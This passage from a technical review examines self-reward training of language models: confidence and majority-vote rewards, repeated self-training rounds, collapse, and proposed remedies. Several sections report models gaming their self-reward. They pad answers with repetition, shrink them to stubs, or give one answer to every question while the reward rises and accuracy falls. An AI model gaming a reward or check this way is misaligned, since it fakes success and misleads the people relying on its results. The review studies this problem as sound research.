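The corollary on the number of rounds has the same problem. It requires T to be at least of the order of log(cκ₀)/log(1 + √(nc)). Since cκ₀ is at most 1, its logarithm is zero or negative, and the condition holds before training begins. In the proof, the upper bound on κ moves towards a fixed point larger than 1 + 1/c, which is above any possible value of κ₀. The bound therefore rises with the number of rounds and does not show that κ falls. Fu and colleagues also give a version for linear softmax models, a simple class in which an answer's log-probability depends linearly on known features. This version has the same two terms in the brackets and the same problem.

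The theorem therefore does not establish independence from the starting model. A weaker claim about confidence is probably still true. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers, and one of them is twice as likely as each of the others. Three exact rounds at β = 1 raise that answer's probability from 2% to 4%, then 14%, then 72%, so a very diffuse model quickly becomes decisive. A repaired theorem might count c only from some later round, but it would then have to prove that the model's confidence by that round no longer depends on the starting model. It would still give no reason to think that the model had become confident in the right answer.

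### A model in which the starting gap sets the final level

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* also predicts exponential curves, but in its equations, where the curves end depends partly on the starting model. The paper tracks two measures of uncertainty, and lower is better for both. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability of an ordinary answer. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the same measure for an answer chosen from several candidates. To choose it, the model discards the candidates it scores below a threshold, then keeps the one with the lowest uncertainty per token.

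Training on the chosen answers pulls the solver towards the verifier, and the verifier improves a little as well. The paper assumes that both fall at speeds that depend on the gap between them, G = U_s − U_v. With a_s and a_v for the two rates, k for a constant and G_∞ for a gap that training never closes, the simplified equations are

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -a_s k\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -a_v k\,(G - G_\infty)$$

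If a_s is larger than a_v, the gap shrinks exponentially to G_∞ and the solver settles at

$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{a_s}{a_s - a_v}\,(G_0 - G_\infty)$$

Suppose the solver starts at 60, the verifier starts at 40, and the gap between them never shrinks below 5. If the verifier never improves, the solver stops at 45. If the verifier improves at half the solver's rate, the fraction in the formula is 2 and the solver reaches 30. An improving verifier therefore lets the solver improve further, but how much further still depends on the initial gap.

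The formula implies that a solver that starts out worse can end up better, which is hard to believe. If the verifier starts at 40 and the solver at 70 instead of 60, the solver finishes at 20, a better result than if it had started at 60. The wider gap keeps the process going for longer and lowers the verifier further. That could only happen if both models had the same rates, and the paper's fits suggest that rates vary a lot. The paper compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model at different stages of training, and the fitted solver rate was about nine times as high for the version with the least prior training as for the one that had already been through reinforcement learning. The rates have to be estimated from the early rounds of each run, so the starting levels alone do not predict where a new model will end up.

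For Phi-4-mini on two sets of maths problems, an exponential curve accounted for more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten epochs of self-training. But many processes that slow down look exponential over ten points, and the paper's equations describe the pattern without being derived from how networks learn. The fit by itself also has the same weakness as the theorem, because uncertainty measures confidence.

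The paper also reports accuracy on the training problems. The last column shows the average when the researchers replaced some of the chosen answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model.

| Model and problems | Before training | After self-training | With some outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, competition maths | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, competition maths | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
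| Phi-4-mini, school maths | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, school maths | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

On school maths, Llama began ten points behind Phi and finished level with it. This shows that a model's starting accuracy can be a poor guide to its final accuracy, but it does not establish the independence from the starting model that Fu and colleagues hoped to prove. Llama may have been able to produce more correct answers that its ordinary samples missed, or had more to gain from learning the expected format. The outside answers made little difference on school maths and added 1.2 and 3.4 points on competition maths. According to the equations, their timing should hardly matter, and accuracy varied by at most 2.2 points between introducing them early, late or evenly.

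### What a theorem about quality would need

In these experiments, confidence and accuracy rose together. A theorem about quality would have to assume a link between them, and the weakest version is that the starting model's most likely answer is usually right. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework makes a similar "tacit assumption" that the most likely answer is useful.

Suppose the model's favourite answer is right on a share A of prompts, and training puts at least 1 − δ of the probability on that favourite for all but a share ε of prompts. The final accuracy is then at least (1 − δ)(A − ε). With A = 70%, δ = 10% and ε = 5%, this lower bound is 58.5%. That could be an improvement, because a model whose favourite is right on 70% of prompts may be right much less often when it samples. But the assumptions that give this lower bound also limit the final accuracy to at most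 77.5%, so the result still depends on A, which is a property of the starting model.

Removing the dependence on the starting model requires a stronger assumption about the reward. Suppose that on every prompt, in every round, the right answer's reward is at least m higher than that of any wrong answer. Each exact update then multiplies the odds of the right answer by at least $e^{m/\beta}$. At m = β = 1, a right answer that starts at 1% probability passes 50% within five rounds, and one that starts at one in a million does so within fourteen. Under this assumption, the influence of the starting probabilities shrinks exponentially over the rounds, and the model becomes confident in the right answer.

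A confidence reward cannot meet this condition on any prompt where the model's most likely answer is wrong, because it gives that answer the highest reward by definition. A self-judge that grades with a written prompt can meet it wherever it grades the right answer highest, and a reliable outside check can meet it on more prompts. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* analyses the outside check, in a loop that fine-tunes a model only on its own reward-verified outputs, and gives finite-sample guarantees for the expected reward. Better models get more outputs past the check, which gives the next round more data, and the analysis also explains why the gains eventually level off. The odds calculation assumes exact updates, but in a real run the one-in-a-million answer has to appear among the samples before any reward can reinforce it.

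## What happens when the rounds are repeated

In the earlier example, filtering answers with a judge that accepted 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones raised the share of right answers from 40% to 52%. Suppose the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, and the same judge grades the new model's answers. The gain from this second round depends on whether the judge makes new mistakes or repeats its old ones.

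If the judge makes new, independent errors in each round, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and accuracy rises from 52% after the first round to 63% after the second and 73% after the third. If the judge always errs on the same answers, the first round removes everything it would reject. It then accepts every answer in the second round, so the generation-verification gap is zero and training has saturated, with accuracy still at 52%.

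Real judges fall between these two cases and can produce worse results than either. Suppose 30% of the wrong answers contain a fallacy that the judge never catches, so it always accepts those answers. Its errors on all other answers are independent from round to round, and it accepts 80% of the right answers and two in seven of the remaining wrong ones. In the first round, it therefore still accepts 50% of all wrong answers.

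| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, fresh errors every time | 40% | 52% | 63% | 73% | 92% |
| Accuracy, same errors every time | 40% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Accuracy, mixed judge | 40% | 52% | 54% | 52% | 37% |
| Share of answers the mixed judge accepts | 62% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 93% |

In each round, the mixed judge rejects a fifth of the right answers by chance but none of the answers with the fallacy, so the fallacious answers come to outnumber the right ones. After six rounds the model is less accurate than it was before training, yet the judge accepts 93% of what it writes. This stage, in which the self-reward keeps rising while true quality falls, is called collapse.

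### How soon the gap closes

Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school maths with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote a short justification and a yes-or-no verdict on its own answers, then trained on the answers it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. The pattern was the same on competition maths. Larger models may gain more per round, but in these runs they did not keep improving for more rounds than smaller ones. Yuan and colleagues stopped their self-rewarding experiment after two self-judged rounds, which may be why they saw so little levelling off.

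The way the model graded mattered more than its size. With multiple-choice grading, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap dropped to near zero after one round. This resembles the judge that repeats its errors, because a model always gives the same answer the same multiple-choice grade, whereas a sampled justification varies. Song and colleagues also found that multiple-choice grading pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100% in one round, while written verdicts slightly improved accuracy on most questions.

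Some of the first round's gain came from better formatting rather than from judging. Fine-tuning taught the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models to put the answer in the required format, which made them more accurate than the answers they had trained on. A model can only learn this once, so formatting may partly explain the large early gains followed by a plateau that Fu and colleagues cite in support of their theory.

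### Rare right answers disappear first

Repeating the rounds also had an effect that average accuracy does not show. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose from round to round when k was small and fell when k was large.

Repeated training can raise a model's single-attempt accuracy while lowering its chance of finding a right answer in many attempts. Suppose a model answers half of its problems correctly 40% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. One attempt succeeds on 22.5% of problems on average, and 64 attempts find a right answer on 98% of them. Now suppose training raises the 40% rate to 90% and lowers the 5% rate to 0.1%. Single-attempt accuracy doubles to 45%, but 64 attempts now succeed on only 53% of problems. Song and colleagues suggest that the models they studied failed to recognise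 correct answers that they rarely gave, and so converged on wrong ones. Once one round has made a correct answer very rare, later rounds have little chance of selecting it.

Reinforcement learning can add to this pressure. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each answer against the others to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. *JURY-RL* (2026) works out the consequences for a majority-vote reward. If a share v of the samples agrees with the majority, the scores are

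$$\text{majority answers: } \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad \text{all others: } -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

When 32 samples split evenly, the scores are +1 and −1. When 31 of them agree, each of the 31 scores only +0.18, and the remaining sample scores −5.6. If that sample is right, the update pushes hardest against the only correct answer. The paper describes this penalty as growing without limit, which slightly overstates the danger, because with 32 samples the penalty can't exceed 5.6, and the combined push against minority answers shrinks as they become fewer.

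### Hundreds of rounds with a majority vote

In reinforcement learning, each training step is a small round, so a run of several hundred steps is a much harder test of repetition than two or three rounds of fine-tuning.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra maths in its pretraining. Each step used 16 problems and 32 answers to each. They then tested the model on competition problems outside its training data. With two of the three training sets, training on the majority vote worked about as well as training on the answer key. With all three, it roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy at its best.

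The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as quickly as in training with the answer key, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The peak was 75% of the final performance of the model trained with the answer key, which kept improving slowly. The self-reward and the model's divergence from the starting model both jumped just as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote a string of nearly random tokens and then the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training on the easier of the other two large sets only delayed the collapse, which came after more than two passes through the data.

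He and colleagues got the same curve when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems. For a while, majority-vote training matched or beat training with the answer key on three sets of competition problems. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tested extensively whether better settings would prevent this. The model eventually got worse under nearly all settings, and even with the most stable choices combined, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

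Sampling more answers per problem for the vote made the model collapse sooner. With 32 answers it collapsed within 180 steps, with 16 it collapsed within 220, and with 8 or fewer it completed the full pass without collapsing. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, so training pushes the model towards that answer more steadily, even when it is wrong.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model, which He and colleagues set at β = 0.005, delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. *SIMIT* shows that if the reference model stays fixed, repeating an exact majority-vote update changes nothing after the first time, so a correct minority answer loses probability only once. But with a penalty this weak, one update is enough for collapse. Taken literally, the formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{200}$, a number with 87 digits, so the optimum is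 itself a collapsed model. A much stronger penalty should prevent collapse, but also most of the improvement.

### Different rewards, different failures

He and colleagues compared five self-rewards on the same model and problems, tuning each separately, and found three kinds of failure. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty, which rewards next-token probabilities far from uniform, declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer, which favours short texts, made the answers shorter and shorter. Models trained with the other two rewards, which average a measure of confidence over the tokens, filled their answers with repetition. A phrase the model has already written several times is very easy to predict, so repeating it raises the average.

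In theory, all five rewards concentrate probability, but the theory doesn't predict the padding or the stubs. Each model learned the easiest way to score well under its own reward. The ranking of the rewards is also less settled than this one comparison suggests. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried, while majority voting worked for some models.

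The easiest way for a model to satisfy a majority vote is to give the same answer to every question. Rahman and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-3B on science questions improved it at first, but after about 500 steps it collapsed as its answers converged towards a single output. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice case in which a collapsed model preferred the same letter for every question and got 12% right.

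That study also suggests that collapse is easier to prevent than to undo. The researchers gradually lowered and then raised how strongly training encouraged exploration. A collapsed model recovered only at a higher setting than the one at which a healthy model had collapsed, so a setting that prevents collapse may not be enough to reverse it.

### A fall without a self-reward

Self-reward may not explain the whole decline in these runs, because a similar curve can appear when the reward is sound. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems and rewarded it only for code that passed an automatic test. In one 200-step run, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell close to zero by the end.

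The reward fell together with accuracy, so the checker had not started rewarding bad code, and this is not collapse in the sense used above. Lin thinks the updates kept narrowing the model around brittle patterns until they overwrote its broader programming ability. Penalties for drifting did not help in shorter runs either. Switching from a basic learning method to GRPO raised final accuracy after ten consecutive 20-step runs from 11.8% to 20.7%, but accuracy still dropped by about 17 points between the peak and the end of each run. The damage was also hard to reverse. When Lin restarted training for 20 steps, the model finished at 81% from the step-50 checkpoint and at zero from the step-150 checkpoint.

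The 200-step curve comes from a single run, though the shorter runs repeated the pattern with several random seeds and at two model sizes. Given this pattern, a rise and fall alone is not evidence against a self-reward. The comparison by Shafayat and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the model trained with the answer key kept improving on the same problems after the majority-vote run had peaked.

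### Which starting models last longer

He et al. gave the same majority-vote training to models from different families and stages of development. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of answers for which the vote gives the same reward as the answer key would. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, every reward is wrong and reward accuracy is zero.

| Starting model | Reward accuracy under majority-vote training |
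|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base model | Near zero by step 200 |
| The same size, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Above 80% throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | Collapsed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on example answers | Rose at first, collapsed later |

Extra training before the first round helped in both families, but the most useful kind differed. The Qwen models with additional maths pretraining or fine-tuning on reasoning were stable, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version did no better than the base model. Every Llama model collapsed, but the instruction-tuned one lasted longest.

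The larger models collapsed sooner. Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable for much longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama variant lasted about 40 steps longer than the 8-billion-parameter version. He et al. suggest that larger models fit a noisy reward more quickly. Two pairs of small models are weak evidence for a trend, and a model that collapses later isn't necessarily more accurate at its peak. Song et al. measured how fast the gap closed rather than when the model broke down, and they saw no effect of size up to 72 billion parameters.

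How long a starting model trains before it collapses might predict how much it can improve. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with the answer key. The step predicted those gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and finding it took less than a fifth of the tokens that full training required.

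A developer choosing between base models could save a lot of computation this way, but the evidence has weak points. With the fastest settings, three of the models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195. Two clusters like these can produce a strong correlation even if there is little correlation within each cluster. The gains were also measured on a single competition with 30 problems. He and colleagues say the test needs no correct answers, but their definition of reward accuracy compares every reward with the answer key. A developer without a key would have to detect collapse differently, perhaps by checking when every vote becomes unanimous.

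### What a model needs before training

A collapse step predicts trouble but doesn't identify what the model lacks. Rahman and colleagues looked for the missing property in Qwen and Llama models trained on maths, science and graph puzzles. When the majority vote was the reward, only the versions of Qwen with extra maths pretraining improved. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained successfully belongs to that line, so their success may be due as much to its pretraining as to their method.

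On maths, Llama learned less than Qwen because its reasoning was less faithful. Rahman and colleagues call written reasoning faithful when it contains what is needed to justify the answer and agrees with it. Many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that did not support them. A lack of variety, the more obvious explanation, does not account for the difference, since Llama kept producing more varied solutions than Qwen.

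The effect appeared even when the rewards were correct. Rahman and colleagues trained models on only eight maths problems, using the answer key. Llama-3.2-3B came within 1% of its highest reward by step 55, when its score on a separate maths test had risen by 10.8 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is half the size, took 170 steps to come as close to its own highest reward, and gained 32.1 points on the test. The researchers conclude that Llama was memorising the eight answers. Whatever the source of the rewards, a model that can earn them without reasoning learns little from more of them.

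They then tried to improve Llama before the self-training began. They continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of maths, fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems, or did both. The fine-tuning used either full reasoning or the final solutions only. Under the majority vote, only the versions fine-tuned on full reasoning improved substantially, and the one that also had the extra pretraining did best. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not help, and the standard instruction-tuned Llama stayed the same or got worse.

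This experiment comes closest to showing that changing the starting model changes the outcome of the same loop. It is less clear that faithfulness was the cause. Fine-tuning on long reasoning changes much else about a model, and another language model graded the faithfulness. The repair also introduced outside supervision before round one, because the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

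### Remedies

The simplest way to avoid collapse is to train on very few problems. He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes drawn from DAPO. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Three repeats at the smaller sizes gave the same result. Training on a 40-problem test set without its answers was also stable, and raised accuracy on both that test and a different one.

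The method is safe on a small set partly because it changes the model less, and there are two compatible explanations for this. He and colleagues found that the smallest set moved the model about half as far from its starting point as 512 problems did, and they suggest that the model learned isolated facts without changing its general behaviour. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the votes on a small set soon become unanimous, after which the reward no longer changes the model.

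A steady supply of new prompts may therefore be part of the problem. In the 600-step runs, a model trained on 32 problems saw each one 600 times, while a model trained on 16,384 problems saw most of them only once. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that new problems keep up the pressure on the model to make its answers agree, until giving the same answer to every problem becomes the easiest solution.

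Having the model write its own questions does not solve this either. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran 15 rounds of R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base. In each round, one copy of the model writes new questions and another trains on the majority answers to them. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and was declining from round 9. To keep the questions challenging, R-Zero rewards those on which about half of the sampled answers agree, but the majority answer is probably least trustworthy on those same questions.

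Shafayat and colleagues did the opposite, with some success. They kept only the one-third of DAPO problems on which the starting model's answers agreed most. The model then went through three passes without collapsing and did about as well as one trained on the full set with the answer key. But this method discards the hard problems, where a developer would most want improvement. In another experiment, they took the starting model's majority answers once and never updated them. Training became stable and performance was comparable to the ordinary method's, so constantly updating the votes had added instability with little benefit.

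*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the label from a different source. In one version, the majority answer to a rephrased question serves as the label for the original, and vice versa. In another, a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the labels. They report stable training and an average improvement of 3.31% over other self-reward methods, with 7.49% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base.

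| Source of the label | MATH-500 | School maths | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Rephrased question | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Slowly updated copy | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Both | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |

The gains over a plain majority vote are a few points on three of the tests. On AIME, the hardest, all three versions did slightly worse, though it has only 30 problems. The large jump on school maths occurs with every method and probably reflects answer format, since the older and smaller Qwen-2 7B already scored 76% in Song and colleagues' tests. Rephrasing also doesn't rule out the worst strategy, because a model that answers "0" to every question, rephrased or not, still earns the full reward. Zhang and colleagues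 claim only that their method makes such shortcuts harder to reach.

The remaining option is to stop training before accuracy falls. Wang and colleagues fit a small language model to each round's text and measure how much harder the next round's text is to predict. In the R-Zero run, this measure of novelty reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, while the variety of the text and the model's uncertainty gave no clear warning. They stop training when the measure stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. But the measure tracks novelty, not correctness, so the nearly random tokens that Shafayat and colleagues saw after collapse would have scored very high when they first appeared.

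Shafayat and colleagues' own stopping rule is more direct. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and checked the model against the correct answers during training. This check can show when to stop because the correct answers come from outside the model, and the small sample was enough because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set.

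## How training on wrong labels can correct other answers

Several experiments ended with higher accuracy than the share of problems on which the model's majority answer was correct before training. If training treated each problem separately, final accuracy would equal that share, because a majority-vote reward could only move the model towards always giving the answer it already gives most often, as in the convergence theorem of He and colleagues.

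### Results above the starting majority

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without the answers. The reward comes from a majority vote among 64 sampled answers to each question. Of these, 32 go into a GRPO update, and the updated model generates the answers for the next vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that this method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Even a single sampled answer from the trained model was right more often than the original model's majority answer.

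Some of this rise may have little to do with reasoning. A smaller model in the study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, initially scored 25.9% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle one, so something other than difficulty was probably lowering its scores. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, and training cut the average to 624. A model that learns to finish its answers within the limit improves on many problems at once, including some where its majority answer was wrong.

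He and colleagues saw transfer between problems more directly. They used a confidence reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Training nevertheless changed the model's greedy answers to two other problems from wrong to right. The same two problems had gone from wrong to right in the earlier single-problem runs, where their highest-scoring samples were usually right. So training on one problem can sharpen the answers to another, but the experiment doesn't show a wrong preference turning into a right one.

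In a harsher test, researchers trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer before training was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, but accuracy still rose on two sets of competition problems.

### One update for many prompts

Wilson and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to analyse one prompt at a time, because each training step uses a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the algorithm computes a gradient, which is the change in the network's parameters that would most quickly make the rewarded answers more likely. It then adds up the gradients and applies the sum to the one network that answers every prompt. A wrong label spoils the gradient for its own prompt, but the gradients for the other prompts also change the answer to that prompt.

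The researchers measured how much of the change in a prompt's output came from that prompt's own gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, the share was between 0.09% and 0.38% for two Qwen3 models. It was 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in batches of 64. These percentages understate the effect because the measure grows with the square of the step length, so a step one-tenth as long changed the output about one-hundredth as much. Taking square roots gives shares of roughly 3% to 9%, which are still small.

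In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a small step along the combined majority-vote update would still raise expected accuracy on 82% of those prompts. The other prompts in the batch contributed almost exactly as much to this improvement as they would have with true labels.

This doesn't fully explain the single-problem runs of He and colleagues, which had no other prompts to outweigh the wrong label. Those runs support the idea that problems share parameters, but the transfer must have come from something useful in the update for the wrongly answered problem, such as a more decisive style of working.

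### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Whether the rest of the batch helps depends on how the errors in its labels combine. Wrong labels that each push the network in a different, random direction largely cancel out, just as a hundred steps of equal length in random directions typically end about ten steps from the start. If the wrong labels all push the same way, their effects add up, and the equivalent walk ends a hundred steps away.

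To make this precise, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

The number λ is the shrinkage. At λ = 0.3, the vote delivers 70% of the true-label update, which has much the same effect as a lower learning rate. Above λ = 1, the update would move away from the right answers. The other part, E⊥, is misdirection, and its relative size is R = ‖E⊥‖/‖G_true‖. For a batch of B prompts, of which a share ε have wrong majority labels,

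$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_t^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_t}$$

Here s_e and s_t are the typical sizes of one prompt's misdirected error and its true-label gradient. ρ_e and ρ_t measure how strongly the errors and the true-label gradients, respectively, point the same way across prompts. The true-label gradients share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to B in large batches. If the errors share no direction (ρ_e = 0), their sum grows only with the square root of B, and R shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. If the errors do share a direction, R never falls below ε(s_e/s_t)√(ρ_e/ρ_t), however large the batch.

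Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, errors and true-label gradients are equally large, and ρ_t is 0.02. The table gives R for errors that share no direction and for errors that are as aligned with one another as the true-label gradients are.

| Prompts in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Shared errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
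| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

Random mistakes in the reward are the simplest case of unrelated errors. If each reward flips with probability q, independently of the others, the expected update is exactly (1 − 2q) times the true-label update. At q = 20%, it has the same direction and is 60% as large, and at q = 50% it is zero.

### Comparing the two updates

Wilson and colleagues computed both updates from the same answers in five Qwen and Llama models and compared their directions by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The raw figure is hard to interpret, because even two true-label updates from different prompts had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84. The researchers therefore split the prompts into halves A and B and corrected for this noise:

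$$c = \frac{\cos(\text{vote}_A,\ \text{true}_B)}{\sqrt{\cos(\text{true}_A,\ \text{true}_B)\,\cos(\text{vote}_A,\ \text{vote}_B)}}$$

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the corrected cosine is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00. It was between 0.99 and 1.02 in all five models, although the margin of error for the Llama models ran from about 0.92 to 1.07. The corrected cosine estimates how closely the updates would agree with unlimited prompts, and updates from a real batch agree less closely. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors on different prompts were about as unrelated as the gradients from a random reward.

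In the most informative test, the researchers kept the error rate fixed and changed which rewards were wrong. They flipped rewards at random in one version, and in the other they marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect answers as right. The table gives the corrected cosine for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
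| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 come from sampling error. The length rule made the same mistake on every prompt, and at 30% its update pointed slightly away from the true update.

The majority vote gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of answers in this comparison. Zuo and colleagues explain how most rewards can be right even when the vote picks the wrong answer to many problems. Suppose 17% of the samples give the most common answer, which is wrong, and 5% give the right one. The vote wrongly rewards the 17% and wrongly gives zero to the 5%, but the other 78% get the same zero that the answer key would give them. On one competition set, only 37% of the labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. A wrong label is still not useful on its own problem, because every right answer to that problem gets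 zero.

The comparison also left out prompts on which every answer was right or every answer was wrong. True labels give no training signal on these prompts, but majority-vote labels often do. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they made up 92 of the batch's 256 prompts. Including them left the corrected cosine almost unchanged at 0.985, but raised the batch's misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. If a starting model never answers many of its training problems correctly, majority voting would therefore add a lot of noise that true labels would not.

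Training experiments with deliberately wrong labels support part of this account. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%, though Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Another study used the model's own wrong answers as fixed labels, and the loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. So the model's own errors are harmful in practice, at least when the labels never change.

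Updating the labels seems to matter. Wilson and colleagues took answers from step 20 of a majority-vote run and relabelled them using the starting model's majority vote. These labels were nearly as accurate as the current model's, but produced only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for the current labels. Shafayat and colleagues got comparable final performance from fixed labels, which is possible if the weaker updates mainly slow training.

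### Repairs on problems outside the training set

Similar updates can produce different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same prompts, once with majority-vote labels and once with true labels, and tested both models on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. Training on its own labels corrected 13 of these (20%), while only 3 of the 68 right majority answers became wrong. Resampling from the trained model without further training would correct about 7% of wrong majority answers by chance. Almost none of the test problems were in the training set, so the corrections must have come from training on other problems. The numbers are small, but a theory that treats each problem separately cannot explain any corrections beyond chance.

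Across all 500 problems, training on self-generated labels raised majority accuracy with 64 samples from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true labels raised it to 84.5%. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with self-generated labels and 26.2 points with true labels. Self-labelling therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the true-label gain in single-answer accuracy but only a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. It still mostly sharpened the model towards answers it could already find by voting.

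Small errors that persist from step to step might explain the gap. Noise within each batch doesn't, since doubling the batch to 512 prompts didn't close it. Over nine steps, the accumulated error grew slightly faster than a random walk, though much more slowly than the accumulated true-label updates. The runs lasted only 26 steps and used about 6,700 of 29,000 available problems, so the model presumably never saw a problem twice. They provide little evidence about the long runs in which majority voting ends in collapse.

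Other experiments found that training corrected far fewer other answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that pooled results from three models after test-time training with majority votes. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%, yet their single-answer accuracy did not fall. Because average accuracy can hold steady despite such losses, a good test of transfer has to count both the problems a model learns to solve and those it can no longer solve, as Wilson and colleagues did.

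### Models that improve on random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to be careful with these results. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. The table shows how its accuracy on MATH-500 changed.

| What earned the reward | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
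| The starting model's majority answer | +27.1 points |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 points |
| A coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 points |

The main result for test-time training used this model and this benchmark, so it is weak evidence that the majority vote supplied useful information. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing or got worse when trained on the meaningless rewards. Shao and colleagues found that test-time training often failed to help these families too. But Zuo and colleagues report gains outside the Qwen family, including 15.1 points on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the two sets of experiments partly conflict.

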